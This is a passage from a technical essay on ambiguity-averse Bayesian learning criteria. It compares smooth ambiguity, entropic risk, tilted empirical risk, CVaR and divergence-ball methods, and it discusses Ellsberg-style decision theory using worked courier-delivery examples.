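3. Under the posterior, p(A) follows a Beta distribution with parameters (α + n)p̄(A) and (α + n)(1 − p̄(A)), where p̄ is the posterior predictive. The first parameter is positive because p0(A) is. If the second is positive too, the density is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and if it is zero then p(A) = 1.
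4. Either way, the posterior gives positive probability to distributions with p(A) > 1 − ε. Losses are non-negative, so each of these has R_p(θ) ≥ (1 − ε)(H − ε).
5. Since ε can be as small as we like, M = H.

In the limit, the learner minimises the loss at the worst possible data point. The sample has no influence on H, however large n is. If every θ reaches the maximum loss somewhere in the data space, as can easily happen with a capped squared error, all values of θ are equally good by this criterion.

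Bariletto and colleagues refer to this limit when they describe their criterion as a smoother variant of methods that use ambiguity sets. This description fits the formula, but the ambiguity set in the limit includes distributions that put nearly all their probability on one disastrous point. A typical ambiguity set has a radius small enough to exclude them.

The shop with ten delivery records shows how much the two can differ. Its posterior for the late rate is Beta(4, 8), and its expected loss from promising next-day delivery equals the late rate.

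| β | Certainty equivalent of the next-day promise |
|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.351 |
| 0.1 | 0.428 |
| 0.01 | 0.786 |
| 0.001 | 0.960 |
| → 0 | 1 |

As β approaches zero, the shop plans for a courier who is late with every parcel, although seven of the ten on record arrived on time. A worst-case planner whose ambiguity set was the central 95% of the same posterior would plan for a late rate of 0.61. A β somewhere between 0.1 and 0.01 would make the shop about as cautious, and it has little reason to go lower.

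The limit depends on the prior guess as well as the data. If α = 0, the posterior contains only reweightings of the observed points, and M falls to the largest loss on any point in the sample.

### Transforming individual losses

The learner could instead apply the exponential to the loss on each data point. Her certainty equivalent would then be

T(θ) = β log ∫∫ exp(h(θ, ξ)/β) p(dξ) Q(dp) = β log ∫ exp(h(θ, ξ)/β) p̄(dξ).

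This is the entropic risk of the loss itself under the posterior predictive p̄.

Jensen's inequality orders the two criteria. It says that, for a convex φ, the average of φ(X) is at least φ of the average of X. Applied to the outcomes under a fixed p, it gives φ(R_p(θ)) ≤ ∫ φ(h(θ, ξ)) p(dξ). Averaging over Q and applying φ⁻¹ then gives C(θ) ≤ T(θ). Applied to R_p(θ) as p varies, the same inequality puts C(θ) above the plain mean. So

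R_p̄(θ) ≤ C(θ) ≤ T(θ)

for every increasing convex φ, provided both criteria use the same one.

The variance of the loss under p̄ is the average variance within each candidate distribution plus the variance of R_p(θ) between candidates. For large β, T(θ) exceeds the expected loss by about the total variance divided by 2β, while C(θ) exceeds it by about the between-candidate variance divided by 2β. The gap between T(θ) and C(θ) is therefore about the average within-candidate variance divided by 2β.

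Take the first section's two shops with the same predictive distribution, one giving equal weight to a 10% and a 50% courier and the other knowing that its courier is late 30% of the time. At β = 0.5, the next-day promise comes out as follows:

| | Two possible couriers | One known courier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Transform on each expected loss, C | 0.339 | 0.300 |
| Transform on each individual loss, T | 0.535 | 0.535 |

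Suppose the weekly promise now has a loss of 0.32 per order. If the transform is applied to expected losses, the shop that knows its courier promises next-day delivery, and the uncertain shop promises delivery within the week. If it is applied to individual losses, both shops promise delivery within the week, mostly because a single parcel is either late or on time.

The appropriate criterion depends partly on how many outcomes the learner will average over. Suppose the shop applies the exponential to its average cost over a batch of N parcels from the same courier. With N = 1, the certainty equivalent is T, which is 0.535 for the uncertain shop. With N = 10, it is 0.359. As N grows, the average cost converges to the courier's late rate and the certainty equivalent approaches C, which is 0.339. The luck of individual parcels therefore averages out for a business with thousands of similar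 orders, but its uncertainty about the courier remains. T is easier to justify for a patient who will have only one operation.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy for acting over time, variation from random outcomes is called *aleatoric* uncertainty, and variation from not knowing the model is called *epistemic* uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that taking the expected value within each model makes an objective neutral to aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares the two placements of the transform, using an exponential utility of the return, and argues that epistemic risk matters more for reinforcement learning. It describes the transform on individual returns as sensitive only to the randomness within models. This is slightly too strong, since disagreement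 between models also widens the predictive distribution and so raises T, although T cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) uses entropic risk at the level of models, as a constraint on the policy, and estimates the gradients by sampling models from a Bayesian posterior.

A learner who cares about both kinds of uncertainty might take the entropic risk within each model and then the entropic risk of the results across the posterior. If she uses the same β both times, the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm and the result is again T, which depends only on p̄. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) combine the two kinds of risk for sequential decisions and similarly find that some versions of their objective reduce to risk-averse learning with the posterior mean of the transition probabilities. To treat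 the two kinds of uncertainty differently, the learner needs a different β at each level. The smooth ambiguity criterion is the extreme case where the inner β is infinite.

### Tilted empirical risk minimisation

Machine learning had already used the exponential on individual losses before Bariletto and Ho applied it to expected losses. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) replaced the average training loss with

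(1/t) log [ (1/n) Σ exp(t h(θ, ξ_i)) ],

and Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, developed the theory further. For t = 1/β this is entropic risk under the empirical distribution. It equals the average training loss in the limit t → 0 and the largest training loss as t → ∞. The KL duality holds here too, with an opponent who reweights data points instead of models. Li and colleagues trace the ingredients back to 1972, when Howard and Matheson used the exponential for sequential decisions and Kort and Bertsekas used it to smooth a maximum.

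They also allow t to be negative, which shifts weight towards points with small losses and so discounts outliers. Positive values give badly fitted points more influence, which can help a neglected subgroup. In their case studies, training took at most two to three times as long as ordinary empirical risk minimisation.

A positive tilt can give mislabelled points too much weight. Suppose 99 of 100 training points have a loss of 0.5 and the other, which is mislabelled, has a loss of 5. With t = 1, the mislabelled point gets 48% of the weight in the gradient. The smooth ambiguity criterion with β = 1 and a Dirichlet process posterior with α = 0 gives it about 1.05%, compared with 1% in the plain average. Few distributions in that posterior put much probability on any single observation, so the point has little effect on how much the expected loss varies.

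Later work on tilting has paid much attention to outliers. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) studies negative t and bounds the gap between the tilted training loss and the true expected loss. The bound holds even when the loss has infinite variance, as long as its moment of order 1 + ε is bounded for some ε between 0 and 1. The gap then shrinks at rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)), provided the tilt weakens suitably as n grows. The paper also gives guarantees for training data with outliers and describes a way to choose t from the data. A negative tilt is thus an example of the optimism that Blanchet and colleagues allow for corrupt samples.

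*Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) applies the method to online learning and tests it on outlier detection and robust regression. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) applies the tilt to quantum variational optimisation, in which an ordinary computer tunes the settings of a quantum circuit.

### Conditional value-at-risk and mean-variance objectives

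The exponential is only one way to penalise the spread of R_p(θ) across the posterior. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which Melo calls average value-at-risk, is the mean of the worst part of a distribution. For a tail fraction δ, it is

CVaR_δ(θ) = min over c of { c + (1/δ) E_Q[max(R_p(θ) − c, 0)] }.

With δ = 0.1, CVaR averages the expected loss over the worst tenth of the posterior. CVaR can also be described using an opponent who reweights the posterior, this time with no penalty for reweighting but a limit of 1/δ on the factor by which any candidate's weight can grow. At δ = 1 the opponent cannot change the weights, so CVaR equals the plain mean. As δ goes to zero, CVaR tends to M, the same worst-case limit as entropic risk.

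A mean-variance objective is the posterior mean of R_p(θ) plus a multiple of its posterior variance. When the multiple is 1/(2β), this objective is the expansion from the previous section.

Three properties matter for a training objective. It is monotone if raising a decision's expected loss under every candidate never improves its score. It is convex if averaging two decisions' expected losses under each candidate never gives a score above the average of their scores. It is smooth if the score has no kinks as the expected losses vary. The table also gives values for decisions C and D from the previous section, which have the same mean and variance but opposite tails. C has a 10% chance of an expected loss of 0.9, and D has a 10% chance of an expected loss of zero.

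| Objective | Monotone | Convex | Smooth | Decision C | Decision D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | 0.676 | 0.490 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.2 | yes | yes | no | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| Mean plus 5 × variance | no | yes | yes | 0.563 | 0.563 |

Entropic risk and CVaR are monotone and convex because each is a maximum, over the opponent's choices, of weighted averages of the expected losses. If the loss is convex in θ, these two properties make the training objective convex in θ too.

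The mean-variance objective is not monotone, which can lead to perverse choices. Suppose there are two equally likely models, with R₁(θ) = θ² and R₂(θ) = 1 for every θ. The obvious choice is θ = 0, which is best under the first model and makes no difference under the second. But with a variance multiple of 2, the objective is 1 at θ = 0 and falls to 0.875 at θ ≈ ±0.71. The learner raises her loss under the first model from 0 to 0.5 to bring it closer to her loss under the second. The objective also has two separate minima, although both expected losses are convex in θ. Entropic risk and CVaR are monotone, so raising the loss under one model without lowering it under another never improves either objective.

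CVaR has kinks because a candidate's influence changes abruptly when it enters or leaves the tail. Candidates outside the tail contribute nothing to the gradient, and Melo notes that the worst-case weights may not be unique when several candidates tie at the threshold. Entropic risk gives every candidate some weight. But Li and colleagues show that the maximum curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to t, so gradient descent needs smaller steps as β falls.

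On the other hand, δ is easier to choose than β. Doubling every loss doubles CVaR and leaves the ranking of decisions unchanged, so a learner can decide to plan for the worst tenth of her posterior without thinking about the units of the loss.

A learner who has trained with entropic risk can still get a bound on CVaR. If the opponent cannot multiply any weight by more than 1/δ, his KL divergence is at most log(1/δ), and the duality gives

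CVaR_δ(θ) ≤ C(θ) + β log(1/δ).

For decision C at β = δ = 0.1, the right side is 0.906 and the true CVaR is 0.9. The bound is much looser for D, where the right side is 0.720 and the true CVaR is 0.5. Minimising the right side over β gives the entropic value-at-risk, a term Li and colleagues take from Ahmadi-Javid (2012), which equals the worst case under a KL budget of log(1/δ).

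## Why a Bayesian might not simply average

All these formulas penalise disagreement between distributions, and a learner needs some reason to do that. Economists usually start from a two-urn experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In the version that Bariletto and colleagues give, each urn holds 100 green and red balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix, typically whichever colour wins.

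If winning the prize has a utility of 1 and losing has a utility of 0, a bet on either colour from the known urn has an expected utility of 0.5. Someone who averages over her beliefs about the unknown urn values a bet on green at g, her average probability of green, and a bet on red at 1 − g. She prefers the known urn for green only if g is below 0.5 and for red only if g is above 0.5, so no prior over the mix can make her prefer it for both colours.

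A concave ψ does. Suppose she considers all 101 possible mixes equally likely and applies the exponential transform with β = 0.5. If k balls are green, a bet on green has an expected utility of k/100, so its certainty equivalent is

−0.5 log [ (1/101) Σ exp(−2k/100) ] ≈ 0.418, with k running from 0 to 100.

By symmetry, a bet on red is worth the same. The known urn has only one possible mix, so its bets are still worth 0.5. She would accept a chance of winning about 8 percentage points lower to avoid the unknown urn.

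### The assumptions of the smooth model

Fitting a pattern of choices doesn't make ψ reasonable, so we need to look at the model's assumptions. In the model of Klibanoff and colleagues, a person chooses between *acts*, such as a bet on green, which assign a consequence to every state of the world. The working version of the paper adds *lotteries*, whose odds everyone agrees on, and *second-order acts*, which pay according to which probability distribution is right. These two kinds of bet reveal ψ. For the unknown urn, one second-order act pays if the mix is 70 green and 30 red.

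Klibanoff and colleagues then make three assumptions:

1. She ranks lotteries by expected utility, with some utility function u.
2. She also ranks second-order acts by expected utility, with a belief Q over distributions and a utility function v that may differ from u.
3. She treats an ordinary act f as equivalent to a second-order act. Under each distribution p, that second-order act pays the sure amount she would accept in place of f if she knew that p was right.

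By the first assumption, the sure amount is c(p) = u⁻¹(E_p[u(f)]). The other two assumptions make the value of f the average of v(c(p)) over Q, which is

∫ ψ(E_p[u(f)]) Q(dp), with ψ = v ∘ u⁻¹.

So she is an ordinary Bayesian about which distribution is right.

A further assumption keeps u and v fixed when new information changes which distributions she considers possible. The model's separation of beliefs from taste rests on this assumption, which lets an economist ask separately what happens if she learns more or if someone more cautious takes her place. Klibanoff and colleagues also show that, unless ψ is linear, an event is ambiguous exactly when the distributions she takes seriously disagree about its probability. (They need ψ to be reasonably well behaved, and it is if it has two continuous derivatives.)

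### Maxmin and variational preferences

Ellsberg's pattern conflicts with the *independence* axiom of expected utility. Under this axiom, if she prefers f to g, she also prefers a coin toss between f and any third act h to a coin toss between g and h. Let K be a bet on the known urn, and let G and R be bets on green and red from the unknown one. A coin toss between G and R wins half the time whatever the mix, so it is equivalent to K. Because she prefers K to R, she must prefer K to a toss between K and R. Because she prefers K to G, she must prefer the toss between K and R to one between G and R. But the toss between G and R is equivalent to K, so she would have to prefer K to itself.

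Models of ambiguity aversion therefore weaken independence and add the axiom that, if f and g are equally good, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either. Bariletto and colleagues credit Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors (2011) with recognising that these models share this preference for mixing.

How much of independence remains determines the rule. The *maxmin expected utility* of Gilboa and Schmeidler, from 1989, is the economists' worst-case rule, which scores each act by its lowest expected utility over a set of distributions. In 2006 Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened independence further and derived *variational preferences*, which score an act by

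min over P of { E_P[u(f)] + c(P) },

where c(P) is a non-negative cost of using P. A cost of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives maxmin. In the translation to learning by Bariletto and colleagues, the unknown state is the data distribution itself, so P is a reweighting of the candidates, and a cost of β times the KL divergence from the posterior gives the exponential smooth criterion of the previous section.

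| Rule | Value of a bet on green from the unknown urn |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.500 |
| Smooth, β = 0.5 | 0.418 |
| Maxmin, 40 to 60 green balls | 0.400 |
| Maxmin, any mix | 0 |

All four give 0.5 if a fair coin chooses the colour, but their rankings respond differently to the stakes. Doubling every utility never changes a maxmin ranking, but it can change a variational one, because the penalty on each weighting stays the same. Adding a constant to every utility changes neither ranking, though it can change a smooth ranking if ψ is not exponential. The framework of Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors also covers smooth rankings with non-exponential ψ. It scores an act by the minimum, over weightings, of a function of the weighting and the act's expected utility under it.

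### The case for plain averaging

The coin toss is also an argument for keeping independence. Anyone who dislikes the unknown urn can choose her colour by tossing a coin, which gives her the same chance of winning as the known urn. The smooth model accordingly values the bet at 0.5 before the toss. But if the toss selects green, the model then values her bet at 0.418, and she would pay to exchange it. A defender of averaging can reasonably ask why, since she learned nothing about the urn from the toss.

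A second argument for plain averaging is that no rule wins more often on average if her beliefs match the process that produces the urns. Suppose that process makes every mix equally likely, and for each of many urns she can either bet on green or take a 45% chance of the same prize. With plain averaging, she bets on green and wins half the time. With the smooth rule at β = 0.5, she takes the 45% chance every time.

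This argument is weaker when one unknown distribution governs all the decisions. A shop that sends 10,000 parcels with one courier has in effect drawn only one urn, because the courier's unknown reliability affects every parcel. The argument also relies on the posterior weights being right, and the learner may have chosen her prior mainly because it made the calculations easy. She can put a prior over her priors, but averaging over them gives a single predictive distribution again.

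Klibanoff and colleagues concede that the normative case for violating independence is debatable, but they think many people would still stand by their choices after deliberating. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) attribute these choices to a misapplied habit. People learn to distrust bets when someone else can set the odds, and they do the same in experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them. If that is right, choices in the urn experiments are poor evidence for building ambiguity aversion into a learning algorithm, except perhaps one that faces an adversary.

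### Epstein's thought experiments

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, attacked the assumption about second-order acts. The example starts with a construction urn of balls labelled r, b and g. A third are labelled r, and the split between b and g is unspecified. A ball drawn from this urn determines the contents of a second urn, which always contains one red ball and two others. The other two are one blue and one green if the draw is r, both blue if it is b, and both green if it is g.

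Epstein expected an ambiguity-averse person to prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and a bet on r to a bet on b. Such a person should also prefer a bet on "b or g" to a bet on "r or g", which is Ellsberg's pattern for labels. But if the candidate distributions are the three possible contents of the second urn, bets on labels are second-order acts. The model requires expected utility for those, so it rules the pattern out. This seems backwards, because the person knows less about b than about blue, which has a probability of at least 1/9 by construction, while b has no such minimum.

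A variation casts doubt on the separation of beliefs from taste. The construction urn now has 90 balls, 30 of them r, and she learns that at least 20 are b and at least 20 are g. A bet on blue should become more attractive, since she knows more. But by symmetry, her beliefs give each label probability 1/3 before and after, so only a change in ψ can account for the difference. Epstein concluded that economists were not justified in using ambiguity aversion measured in urn experiments in models of asset markets, as several papers had done.

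Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein's candidates leave out what the person knows. How the labels divide in the construction urn is itself uncertain, so the candidates should be its possible contents. With six balls, two of them r, there are five:

| Balls labelled b and g | 4 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
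| Probability of drawing blue | 5/9 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Probability of drawing b | 4/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

Red and r have probability 1/3 in every column. With equal weights and β = 0.5, a bet on blue is worth 0.309 and a bet on b 0.279, both less than 1/3. So the model produces Epstein's preferences, and the aversion is stronger for labels, as he thought it should be. If she learns that there is at least one b and one g, the first and last columns drop out, and this change in her beliefs alone raises the value of the bet on blue to 0.325.

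Epstein had anticipated part of this. The construction urn might exist only in the person's mind, as her theory of how the second urn came about. He argued that if the modeller can always enlarge the set of states, no behaviour could refute the assumption about second-order acts. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the assumption can be tested with physical urns. They also require the states to be chosen so that every relevant piece of information corresponds to a set of them.

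Epstein's claim that the model depends on mistakes with known odds involves the same disagreement. Suppose an experimenter announces that the person's own beliefs about the labels are the true odds. The announcement removes the ambiguity but should not change her beliefs, so it should not change her choices either. In the enlarged model her choices do change, because only one set of contents remains possible and there is therefore no premium.

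This reply seems to work, but it makes the division between the two layers of probability important. Uncertainty with known odds belongs inside each candidate distribution, and only uncertainty without known odds belongs in Q. Suppose a company has trained models for thousands of similar shops and precisely estimated how couriers' late rates vary. For its next shop, that variation is close to a lottery with known odds. The reply implies that the company should average over it, even if a Bayesian program stores it as a prior over distributions.

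Epstein's other experiment separates the smooth model from maxmin. Two people who have never met each fill an urn with 50 red and blue balls. One bet pays if a ball drawn from the first urn is red, and the other pays if a ball drawn from the second is red. Epstein thought a coin toss between the two bets should be worth no more than either, because bets on unrelated urns do not hedge each other. Klibanoff and colleagues think it should be worth more, because it halves the exposure to each urn.

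Suppose each urn has 10 or 40 red balls with equal probability, independently. With β = 0.5, either bet alone is worth 0.415 and the coin toss is worth 0.456. Under maxmin all three are worth 0.2, since the worst case has 10 red balls in both urns. Klibanoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji in which ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the mixture. In learning, too, a prediction rule that relies a little on each of several independently estimated quantities has a more stable expected loss than one that relies on a single quantity, and the smooth criterion rewards that stability.

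### Recovering beliefs and attitudes from choices

Even if Q and ψ are distinct in principle, choices among ordinary acts need not determine both, as Epstein points out. If ψ is linear, for example, such choices determine only the predictive distribution. This matters in the field, where people buy assets and insurance but rarely bet on which probability distribution is right.

Even with a concave ψ, a single choice can fail to distinguish two people who differ in both their beliefs and their β. Suppose one person thinks that the unknown urn has 20 or 80 green balls, with equal odds, and has β = 0.5. Another thinks it has 40 or 60, also with equal odds, and has β ≈ 0.022. Both value a bet on green at 0.415. If the prize is worth half as much utility, the first values the bet at 0.228 and the second at 0.215. An observer can therefore tell them apart from several choices at different stakes,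 at least if the observer already knows that both use the exponential transform.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give a more general answer. They derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts, without asking about second-order ones. They study the case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true distribution, and there her choices determine the components of the model uniquely. Formally, Denti and Pomatto require a function k from states to distributions such that, under every candidate p,

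p( { ω : k(ω) = p } ) = 1.

Here ω is a complete description of the world, including all the data anyone could collect. If someone draws from the unknown urn forever, replacing the ball each time, the long-run share of green reveals the mix. A bet on that share is an ordinary act, and it is equivalent to a bet on the mix.

Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition because an endless sample determines the source's distribution, but the condition may fail under distribution shift. If the courier closes a depot after the records end, the earlier records can't determine the new rate of late deliveries, however many there are. A bet on the new rate becomes an ordinary act only if the relevant states also include data from after the closure.

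### Changing plans after new information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's main objection is that ambiguity aversion leads to bad behaviour over time, such as paying to avoid free information. This can happen with an urn that holds one red ball and two others, which are equally likely to be both blue or both green. A ball is drawn, and a person wins the prize if it is green or if it matches the colour she has chosen, red or blue.

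Beforehand, choosing blue wins on blue or green, which has probability 2/3 for either mix. Choosing red wins on red or green, which has probability 1/3 if the others are blue and 1 if they are green. With β = 0.5, choosing blue is worth 0.667 and choosing red is worth 0.563, so she plans to choose blue.

Now she hears that the ball is not green, and may choose again. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the others are blue rises to 3/4. Red now has probability 1/3 if they are blue and 1 if they are not, while blue has probability 2/3 or 0. Both colours average 1/2, but she values red at 0.435 and blue at 0.402, so she switches to red. If she foresees this, she will accept a chance of winning up to 0.10 lower to avoid hearing the news. Someone who simply averages is indifferent between the colours before and after the news, and has no reason to avoid it.

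One reply is that she should stick to her plan. Blue was attractive because it complemented the prize for green, and she can still act on that reason even though the ball is not green. This restores consistency, but her choice now depends on a prize she can no longer win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare such behaviour to caring about sunk costs.

Another reply is to restrict beliefs. Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin can avoid reversals if the set of distributions has a "rectangular" structure that matches the order in which information arrives. The conditions are stricter in the smooth model. If both periods involve ambiguity, the decision-maker can be consistent while ignoring what can no longer happen only if ψ is exponential (or linear) and her beliefs satisfy a complicated condition. The urn example uses an exponential ψ, so the beliefs in it must violate that condition.

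### Choosing φ for a learning algorithm

A learner who trains one model on a fixed dataset makes no choice halfway through, but she still faces a version of this problem. Let D be the sample she will receive, θ(D) the parameter she will choose after seeing it, and Π her prior over distributions. She could judge a training rule in advance by either of two numbers:

∫ φ( E_D[R_p(θ(D))] ) Π(dp) or ∫ E_D[ φ(R_p(θ(D))) ] Π(dp),

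where E_D averages over samples drawn from p. With a linear φ the two agree. With a convex φ, minimising the posterior criterion V(θ) after seeing each sample minimises the number on the right, but generally not the one on the left. The right-hand number also penalises variation in expected loss due to the luck of the sample.

It is probably the better target for someone who will train once and use the result for years, because she is stuck with the expected loss that her particular sample gives her. A company that trains thousands of models on separate samples from the same source has more reason to care about the left-hand number.

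The formula on the right is an ordinary average of φ(R_p(θ)), so a learner who minimises V(θ) is a plain Bayesian whose loss depends on the unknown distribution p. A traditional Bayesian can still ask why that loss should be a convex function of the long-run average. Sometimes the reason is practical. If a courier company loses its contract when too many parcels are late, an average late rate of 50% may cost it far more than five times as much as a rate of 10%. The company can then estimate φ from the contract, without consulting anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

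Where no such cost exists, the economic justification is less direct. Epstein's complaint that the smooth model needs more ingredients than maxmin is weaker here, because Bariletto and Ho compute Q instead of inferring it from choices. But the computed Q may not accurately represent the learner's beliefs. The chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* treats doubts about the prior and the likelihood as separate kinds of uncertainty, whereas a single β applies the same aversion to all the uncertainty in Q.

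If she tunes β by cross-validation, it becomes a regularisation setting, like the penalty in ridge regression, and no longer measures a taste. The axioms do not support one value over another, so the evidence for a value has to come from how well the trained model predicts. Carrying the tuned value to a new dataset would be much like the calibration exercise that Epstein criticised. Klibanoff and colleagues' defence of that exercise applies only if Q correctly represents the available information in both settings.

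## How the hedge depends on the posterior and the sample size

Both the prior and the transform φ make the smooth criterion differ from the average loss on the sample. The prior does so even when φ is linear, so it is easiest to start with that case.

### The prior as a regulariser

Recall that plain averaging over a Dirichlet process posterior gives the sample average a weight of n/(α + n) and the expected loss under the prior guess p0 a weight of α/(α + n). In linear regression with squared error, this becomes ridge regression if the response and all the inputs are independent standard normal variables under p0. Multiplying out (y − θᵀx)², the loss on inputs x and response y, shows why:

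R_{p0}(θ) = E[y²] − 2θᵀE[xy] + θᵀE[xxᵀ]θ = 1 + ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The middle term vanishes because p0 contains no relationship between inputs and response. Multiplying the objective by (α + n)/n and dropping the constant leaves the minimiser unchanged, and the result is

(1/n) Σ (y_i − θᵀx_i)² + (α/n)‖θ‖².

This is ridge regression with penalty α/n. With a single input, the solution is Σx_i y_i / (Σx_i² + α). If the squared inputs average 1 and least squares gives a coefficient of 2, a prior with α = 5 shrinks it to 1.6 when n = 20 and to 1.995 when n = 2,000.

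The coefficients shrink here because the inputs predict nothing under p0, whereas in the standard Bayesian account of ridge regression they shrink because they have a normal prior. A learner who expects a relationship can build it into p0, and the penalty then pulls θ towards the coefficients that fit p0 best. Bariletto and Ho suggest using p0 to encode known correlations between inputs when data are scarce.

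They also obtain the lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, by giving the input with coefficient θ_j a variance of 1/|θ_j| under p0. That input then contributes θ_j²/|θ_j| = |θ_j| to R_{p0}. However, this p0 changes with the coefficients that the learner is trying out, so it is hard to interpret as a belief about the data. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, prove more generally that any regularised form of empirical risk minimisation is equivalent to Bayesian averaging with a suitable prior resembling a Dirichlet process.

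The prior makes the objective vary less from sample to sample, because R_{p0}(θ) does not depend on the sample, but it also adds a bias of α/(α + n) times the difference between R_{p0}(θ) and the true expected loss.

### The posterior variance of the expected loss

Curvature adds a penalty of about γ/2 times the posterior variance of R_p(θ), which we can calculate exactly for a Dirichlet process.

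Draw p from the posterior, then draw two data points ξ and ξ′ independently from p. Given p, the product h(θ, ξ)h(θ, ξ′) has mean R_p(θ)², so its overall mean is the posterior mean of R_p(θ)². We can also find this mean without reference to p, using an urn scheme that Blackwell and MacQueen described in 1973. The first point comes from the predictive distribution p̄. The second repeats the first with probability 1/(α + n + 1), and is otherwise a fresh draw from p̄. Therefore

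E_Q[R_p(θ)²] = [1/(α + n + 1)] E_p̄[h²] + [(α + n)/(α + n + 1)] (E_p̄[h])².

Subtracting (E_p̄[h])², the square of the posterior mean, gives

Var_Q(R_p(θ)) = Var_p̄(h(θ, ξ)) / (α + n + 1).

Bariletto and Ho give the special case in which the loss is 1 if some event occurs and 0 otherwise. For the shop's next-day promise, the variance is (1/3)(2/3)/13, which matches the standard deviation of 0.13 given earlier.

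With the exponential transform, the premium is therefore

C(θ) − R_p̄(θ) ≈ Var_p̄(h) / (2β(α + n + 1)).

With a Dirichlet process posterior, every decision with a variable loss incurs the premium, because the variance of the expected loss between candidate distributions is always a fixed fraction of the variance of the loss between data points. Such a posterior represents the kind of disagreement that a finite sample leaves. To this order of approximation, the criterion matches a transform on individual losses with β(α + n + 1) in place of β. Multiplying β = 1 by 101 makes the tilt very mild, which is why a mislabelled point that took 48% of the weight under a tilted loss got only about 1.05% under the smooth criterion.

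The same urn argument with three draws gives the next term in the expansion, which is

μ₃ / (3β²(α + n + 1)(α + n + 2)),

where μ₃ is the third central moment of the individual loss under p̄. For a fixed β this falls like 1/n², so the mean-variance approximation improves as data accumulate.

The concentration α affects the premium as well as the mean. Suppose the shop with ten records keeps a prior guess of even odds but raises α from 2 to 20. The prior guess then counts as much as 20 deliveries and outweighs the data, so the predicted late rate rises from 0.33 to 0.43. The extra weight also reduces the posterior standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.09, and at β = 0.1 the premium falls from 0.095 to about 0.04. A learner who raises α only to strengthen the ridge penalty therefore also weakens her hedge.

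All this assumes a bounded loss, but squared error is unbounded when p0 is normal, and the expansion can then be finite while the criterion is infinite. A draw from the posterior puts a weight B, between 0 and 1, on a single random point, which comes from p0 with probability α/(α + n). The prediction error at such a point is normal with variance 1 + ‖θ‖². The average of exp(Bh/β) over p0 is infinite whenever B ≥ β/(2(1 + ‖θ‖²)), and B exceeds this threshold with positive probability if β < 2(1 + ‖θ‖²). If β < 2, the criterion is therefore infinite for every θ. Bariletto and Ho exclude this case by assuming that the loss never exceeds some K, which a learner can ensure by capping the loss or restricting the data to a bounded region. A simulation would not reveal the problem, because an average over finitely many draws is always finite.

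### Comparison with a divergence ball

If the individual loss has variance 1, α is negligible and n = 100, the premium is about 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. Worst-case methods usually add a larger premium.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, study an opponent who may reweight the n data points within a ball around the empirical distribution. If he gives weight p_i to point i, he must satisfy

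½ Σ (np_i − 1)² ≤ ρ,

which limits the chi-squared divergence from the empirical distribution to ρ/n. Write p_i = 1/n + u_i. The u_i sum to zero, and the sum of their squares is at most 2ρ/n². The reweighting raises the mean loss by Σu_i(h_i − h̄), where h_i is the loss on point i and h̄ is the average loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this increase is at most

√(2ρ/n²) · √(n s²) = √(2ρ s²/n),

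where s² is the sample variance of the loss. The opponent reaches this limit by making u_i proportional to h_i − h̄, unless some weight would then be negative. With ρ = 1 and n = 100, a negative weight would require a loss more than seven standard deviations below the mean. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for a loss with range M, the penalty falls short of the limit by at most 2Mρ/n, and that with enough data it equals the limit with high probability.

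At ρ = 1, the ball adds a penalty of √0.02 ≈ 0.14 in the example, which is about 1.4 times the sample average's standard error of 0.1. The smooth criterion adds 0.05 standard errors at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = 0.1. The table also shows how often the sample average plus the penalty would be at least as high as the true expected loss, for one fixed decision under a normal approximation to the sampling error.

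| | Penalty, n = 100 | Covers the truth | Penalty, n = 10,000 | Covers the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, β = 1 | 0.005 | 52% | 0.00005 | 50% |
| Smooth, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 69% | 0.0005 | 52% |
| Ball, ρ = 1 | 0.14 | 92% | 0.014 | 92% |

With a fixed β, the smooth premium falls like 1/n while sampling error falls only like 1/√n, so the premium soon becomes too small to act as a safety margin. Duchi and Namkoong's penalty shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. This lets them guarantee that the true expected loss of their solution exceeds the minimised robust objective by at most a constant times ρ/n, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as ρ grows.

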